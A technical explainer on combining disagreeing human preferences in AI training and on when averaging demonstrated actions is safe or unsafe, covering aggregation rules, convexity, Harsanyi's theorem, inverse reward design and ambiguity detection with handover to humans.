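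Current data fall short of this. Aiyer and Shao cite a public chatbot comparison site that collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes may be about different questions. Their method also uses consistency as a measure of how strong a preference is, so someone who reliably prefers one spelling to another would appear to care about it a great deal.

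Halpern and colleagues report that, besides two comparisons per person, asking people to pick the best of three responses can identify the mix of preference types under some conditions. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues also argue for richer feedback than two-way choices when the groups are unobserved.

### One policy still has to choose

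A chatbot with a perfect model of the disagreement still has to send one response. Suppose 70% of users value a short response at 10, a medium one at 6 and a long one at 0. The other 30% value them at 0, 5 and 10. The main options then compare as follows:

| Policy | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average: always short | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Best for the worst-off group: always medium | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
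| Random, in proportion to group size | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Personalize, with the right group 90% of the time | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging utilities gives the minority nothing here, but it does not favor a compromise for its own sake, as pooling comparisons can. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for three political groups. Pooling ranked the third of four answers first, although every group ranked it second or third, while the average reward favored the fourth, "not at all likely". A moderate change in which answers appeared in the comparisons also changed the pooled winner. The researchers selected the question, so the example shows that such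 reversals can occur with real opinions, but not how often they do.

Maximizing the average requires information about who gave each label. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same user allow an approximate correction. When every type of user labels every pair, they find a loss that leads to the right policy without a separate reward model, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the remaining pairs and still be correct. Fitting a reward model for each type avoids the problem but requires more training and storage.

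*Protecting the worst-off group*, or max-min aggregation, chooses the response whose lowest group utility is highest. It can stop a majority from imposing a response that a minority can't accept. But it requires comparing how well off different people are, which can't be inferred from their choices. Adding 10 to the minority's utility for every response in the example doesn't change the minority's choices, but the lowest utilities become 10 for short, 6 for medium and 0 for long, so max-min now picks the short response. The average still ranks the three responses in the same order.

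Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an aggregation rule must give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices, then under weak conditions it has to be a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant. Halpern and colleagues, however, report that once two comparisons per person have identified the types, a developer can optimize any measure of social welfare. The two results are compatible if the developer adds a common scale, for example by setting each person's worst response to 0 and best to 1. That scale is an assumption about how to compare rewards between people, and collecting more comparisons from them can't confirm it.

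Max-min can also let any component of a mixture rule out a policy, however few people that component represents, and even if it is only noise and protecting it helps nobody. Shen and colleagues warn that components may encode malicious preferences, and suggest checking each one against safety data and disabling any that favor harmful responses.

Personalizing avoids the tradeoff when the response given to one user doesn't affect anyone else. It requires evidence about the user, which a new user hasn't supplied. Halpern and colleagues note that personalizing could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and this risk has led to proposals to limit it. Shirali and colleagues write that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

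*Asking the user* removes the need to guess. In the example, a wrong guess has a penalty of 10, so asking is better whenever its own penalty is less than 10 times the chance of guessing wrong. The system should therefore ask if the penalty for asking is below 0.1 when it is 99% sure, or below 4 when it is 60% sure. A chatbot can also show several responses and let the user pick, which works for a choice between a short and a long answer but not for an action that the system can take only once.

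## When an average is harmless and when it is unsafe or incoherent

A system that can act only once must choose one answer, and sometimes the average of the good answers is also good. If some drivers take a stretch of road at 28 km/h and others at 32 km/h, a car can safely drive at 30. But when some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a car that averages their paths drives into the obstacle.

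### The convexity test

The two cases differ in the shape of the set of acceptable outputs. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Every blend of acceptable outputs is acceptable exactly when the set is convex. The acceptable speeds form a single range, which is convex, but the acceptable steering angles form two ranges with a gap between them, so a blend of angles from both ranges can land in the gap.

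*Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation* (Ghahramani, 1994) gives an early example of how averaging valid answers can produce a wrong one. It uses a simplified vocal tract in which different tongue settings can produce the same vowel. Ghahramani fitted a mixture of 60 bell curves to settings and sounds, then used it to recover a tongue setting from a vowel's resonant frequencies. Taking the mean of the mixture produced vowels that were off by 170 Hz on average, while using only the most probable curve reduced the error to 16 Hz. Both answers came from the same fitted mixture, so the large error came from averaging, not from poor learning.

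A set that fails the test can still contain a particular average. Suppose two posts stand in the road with just enough room for a car between them. If half the drivers pass both posts on the left and half pass both on the right, the average path goes safely through the middle. Datres and colleagues call this kind of lucky success a "fortuitous compatibility with the task constraints". If 70% of the drivers go right instead, the average shifts from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where the left path is at −1 and the right path is at +1, and the car may hit a post.

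Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, tested this on a simulated task with two demonstrated routes around an obstacle. Policies that sampled a route had a success rate 72 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 32 to 93) than one trained with absolute error. When Yang changed the task so that the path between the routes also reached the goal, the difference was −4 points. But on Yang's other tasks, the measured number of modes did not predict how much sampling helped.

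The test also depends on how the outputs are represented. Compass headings of 350° and 10° are both nearly north, but averaging the numbers gives 180°, which is south. Averaging the headings as unit vectors gives north. Similarly, two settings of a robot arm's joints can put its hand in the same place, but the average of those settings can put it somewhere else.

### Choosing by expected cost

Convexity separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank them. Decision theory ranks possible actions by expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

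In the steering example, let the steering angle equal the car's position as it passes the obstacle. A position within 0.5 of the center causes a collision, which costs 100, and any other position costs nothing:

| Policy | Expected squared error | Expected collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer 0 | 1.01 | 100 |
| Always steer +1 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Copy the drivers' full distribution | 2.02 | 0.00003 |
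| Sample from a single bell curve fitted to the drivers | 2.02 | 38 |

The last two policies have the same squared error, but the expected cost of the second is more than a million times higher.

The best action need not be at the center of a mode. Suppose wide swerves also carry a penalty equal to the square of the car's position, and the car misses its intended position by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best angle is then about 0.83, which is a gentler turn than most drivers made but still keeps the car far enough from the obstacle.

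The best action also depends on why the drivers disagreed. Suppose a parked truck, visible to the drivers but not to the policy, always blocks one side of the road, the left as often as the right. The recordings still split evenly between −1 and +1, but only one side is safe each time. If hitting the truck also carries a penalty of 100, either turn has an expected penalty of 50, so stopping is better if its penalty is 5. We can't tell from the steering angles alone whether one side or both sides were safe.

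### When averaging is right

Averaging is right when the answers are noisy estimates of one quantity and the loss grows with the square of the error. If four people measure a gap and their errors are independent and typically 2 cm, their average is typically off by 1 cm. Averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share, such as one from a badly marked tape.

The same reasoning supports combining the predictions of several models, known as an *ensemble*. For any set of estimates,

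squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

If two models estimate a car's speed as 28 and 32 km/h and the true speed is 31, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The average estimate, 30, has a squared error of 1, which equals that average of 5 minus the estimates' variance of 4.

Averaging fails when the estimates describe different things. In another of Ghahramani's examples, four sensors respond to two objects in a room, but each training example gives the location of only one. Ordinary regression would always predict a single location between the two. His mixture model put high probability near both true locations. He notes that it still couldn't distinguish two objects from one object that might be in either place.

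Averaging can also be right for uncertain rewards. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over the rewards that an expert might be pursuing. They prove that the best policy for the mean of those rewards also has the smallest expected loss compared with knowing the true reward. The proof has three steps:

1. A fixed policy visits each state a certain number of times on average, with later visits counting for less. These numbers don't depend on the reward.
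2. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the number of visits times the reward there.
3. The expected value under uncertain rewards is therefore the same sum with the mean reward in place of the true one.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a taxi's passenger wants to go to the airport and a 40% chance that they want to go to the station. The right destination is worth 10, and anywhere else is worth 0. The mean reward is then 6 for the airport, 4 for the station and 0 for a field halfway between them. Planning with the mean rewards therefore sends the taxi to the airport, whereas averaging the two routes might send it to the field.

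The result assumes that the taxi maximizes expected reward, regardless of variance. It also assumes that the uncertainty will not be resolved, because the policies in the proof can't change as the taxi learns more about the reward. If the taxi can ask the passenger for a reward penalty of 1, asking first has an expected reward of 9, compared with 6 for driving straight to the airport. A taxi that plans only with the mean reward would never ask, because its plan values the airport at 6 whatever the passenger replies.

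### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Planning on the mean reward can be dangerous when an outcome is disastrous under some of the possible rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. She forgets about lava, which her training map doesn't contain. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through the lava.

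"Inverse Reward Design" treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A candidate for the true reward is more probable if the behavior that the written reward produces on the training map scores well under that candidate. That map has no lava, so a candidate that heavily penalizes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot is therefore very uncertain about the reward for lava but fairly sure about the rewards for dirt and grass.

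Uncertainty about the reward has no effect if the robot plans on the mean. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 2 points, and the robot gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is worth +2 on average, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is −8, so the robot goes around.

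In tests on simulated maps with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target, which misled the robot that followed the written reward. The cautious robot did worse because planning with the classifier's labels made it harder to infer which rewards were plausible.

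Worst-case planning needs a reference point, but planning on the mean reward does not. Suppose action 1 is worth 5 under one possible reward and 2 under another, while action 2 is worth 1 and 4. Action 1 has the better worst case, 2 compared with 1. Subtracting action 2's value under each reward doesn't change how the actions compare under that reward, but it makes action 1 worth 4 and −2 and action 2 worth 0 under both, so action 2 now has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and average behavior on the training map worked best.

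The main drawback is that the robot is too cautious. It avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in their example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will make better use of the uncertainty.

### Coherent averages and incoherent blends

Here, a policy is *incoherent* if no plausible goal would explain its actions taken together. The goal has to be plausible because one can always invent a reward for doing exactly what the policy did.

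A policy that maximizes an averaged reward is internally consistent, even if nobody holds that reward. The taxi that drives to the airport, for example, follows one plan. A reward model that ranks a compromise first also gives a policy a stable goal, even though the compromise is nobody's first choice. The policy's behavior is then predictable, though its goal isn't necessarily good.

Blended actions often serve no likely goal. When some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, blending them can make the car hit the obstacle or waver between the two sides. Yang's method, ElevateHead, addresses the wavering. It groups the demonstrations into modes, learns where they branch, picks one mode at the first branch, and feeds that choice to the network at every later step.

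On a simulated kitchen task with four parts, one version of the method made a new choice whenever the robot seemed to stall, about four times per attempt. It completed all four parts in 23% of attempts. The next version used the same trained networks but kept its first choice, and it completed all four in 45%. A Behavior Transformer, which chooses again for every chunk of actions, did so in 29%.

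There is also an ethical argument for averaging people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, if three conditions hold:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- Society also ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility, using the same probabilities.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too.

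The third condition means that society's ranking can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a coin flip decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles, and by the second condition the same is true of society's. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, averages this way for every possible mixture. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, the weights can't be negative.

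Another rule can choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, B gives them 0 and 10, and C gives them 4 each. A coin flip between A and B gives each person an expected 5, so both prefer it to C. A policy that scores every outcome by the utility of its worst-off person gives the coin flip 0 and C 4, so it chooses C. A sum with equal weights gives the coin flip 10 and C 8, so it chooses the coin flip.

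The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition. If two patients need the same kidney and would benefit equally, the sum of utilities is the same whether a doctor gives it to the first patient or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can reply that fairness should count as part of each outcome, but then the utilities have to cover how the decision was made as well as who got the kidney.

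Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem describe only how people rank gambles, which may not measure how well off they are. The theorem also can't settle how much each person's interests count, because doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the sum unchanged. People also disagree about probabilities, and when they do, the theorem's conditions generally conflict. For example, two people may both want a bet because each expects to win, but society has little reason to respect that agreement.

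Harsanyi's argument, even if correct, doesn't justify the usual way of training reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, which can differ from the ranking given by every reasonable weighted sum of utilities.

### Risks of keeping every mode, or only one

A policy that accurately copies the demonstrators also copies their dangerous behavior. If 2% of drivers cut dangerously close to the obstacle, the policy will do so on 2% of its passes. Over 100 independent passes, the chance of at least one dangerous pass is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

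Averaging can be safer than sampling from the demonstrated actions. Suppose 98% of drivers pass with a turn of +1 and the reckless 2% pass with a turn of +0.2, which causes a collision. The average turn is +0.984, which avoids the collision. Always choosing the most common mode would also avoid it.

Removing rare modes isn't always safe, because the rare action may be an emergency stop. Frequency alone doesn't distinguish a reckless habit from a valuable exception, so developers need to judge modes by their consequences.

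A system can also lose common modes without anyone intending it. He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, trained a diffusion policy on demonstrations of a robot opening one of three drawers, with each drawer opened in a third of the demonstrations. In 100 runs, the policy opened the bottom drawer 85 times, the middle one 15 times and the top one never. Its success rate was 100% because opening any drawer counted as a success, so the success rate did not reflect the lost mode.

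In image restoration, the amount of uncertainty that realism adds depends on the size of the image. Cohen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the uncertainty of a restoration for a given mismatch with the true distribution of possible originals. When their measure of mismatch is 1, the limit is 1.04 times the inherent uncertainty for a single number, 1.75 times for 100 numbers and 1.97 times for 10,000. Restoring a large image can therefore nearly double the uncertainty, as perfect realism would, before the result is perfectly realistic. Part of this effect comes from holding the total mismatch fixed, since the same total is a smaller mismatch per pixel in a larger image.

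### Noticing ambiguity and handing over

A system can avoid both blending and guessing if it notices the ambiguity in time. He and colleagues do this with the diffusion policy's own noise predictions, in four steps:

1. Take a set of positions near the robot's hand and feed each one to the network as a candidate action.
2. Treat each noise prediction as an arrow that indicates where the policy would move the hand.
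3. Group the arrows into clusters by fitting mixtures of bell curves.
4. Add the disagreement in direction between clusters to a multiple of the variance within them. If the total exceeds a threshold, give control to a human operator for a few steps.

The disagreement is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the clusters' average arrows. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, as left and right do in the steering example. He and colleagues measured how many steps of human control the robot needed to succeed every time:

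| Task | Problem | Human steps | Human steps, best of three earlier methods | Steps in the full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | Unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 76.6 |
| Stack cups | Poor view of the alignment | 5.4 | 21.2 | 147.8 |
| Open a drawer | Three possible drawers | 8.0 | 16.0 | 114.8 |

On the drawer task, the only one that tests a choice between modes, the operator controlled about 7% of the steps.

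An operator isn't always necessary. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting physical help. The policy proposes several plans, another model predicts their outcomes, and a vision-language model assigns a probability to each plan matching the instruction and to "none of the above". The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and then learns from the correction.

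The cutoff comes from *conformal prediction*. The researchers run the system on tasks with known answers and set the cutoff so that the right options clear it in a chosen share of those tasks, such as 90%. The same rate should hold for new tasks of the same kind, but not necessarily for unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods without this calibration.

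*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) also uses conformal prediction. Of 60 ambiguous requests, the system interpreted 35 correctly, failed on 9 and flagged 16 as uncertain. It was correct on about 80% of the requests it didn't flag, which is still a high error rate for an operating room. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a language-model agent to ask for missing details. The agent asked for details on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined.

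These methods can miss ambiguity when the policy is overconfident. Zhang and colleagues drew ten action sequences from a standard diffusion policy at a point where two routes were possible. All ten took the same route, so a detector based on disagreement between samples would miss the ambiguity. In one of Yang's tasks, every demonstration had a different arrangement of objects. The network predicted one of two ways to push with near certainty, although the arrangement of nearby examples predicted the demonstrator's choice only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common way.

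A method can also fail because of how it measures uncertainty. Yang's method originally committed to a mode only if the entropy of its choice was at least half the maximum for the number of clusters. An even choice between 2 clusters out of 30 has only 20% of that maximum, so the method could treat a real choice as settled. When the starting positions varied widely, it split two routes into about 30 clusters and committed in only 22% of attempts. After Yang lowered the threshold to the entropy of an even two-way choice, it committed in 81%. Route switches fell from 1.38 to 0.35 per attempt when the policy replanned at every step, and success rose from 74% to 91%.

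A system that detects several modes doesn't always need to ask which one to follow. If both sides of the obstacle are safe, the car should pick one. If a hidden truck blocks one side, it should stop or ask, provided there is time and stopping is safe. A car on a fast road may be unable to do either, so it has to notice the ambiguity earlier or choose the side where it would do less harm.

Asking a user to choose a mode also helps only if the policy can act on the answer. ElevateHead accepts a chosen mode as an input. In the kitchen task, the robot started with the part of the task that matched the chosen mode in 95% of successful attempts. But it completed all four parts between 7% and 84% of the time, depending on the mode, so a user could request a mode that the robot had barely learned.
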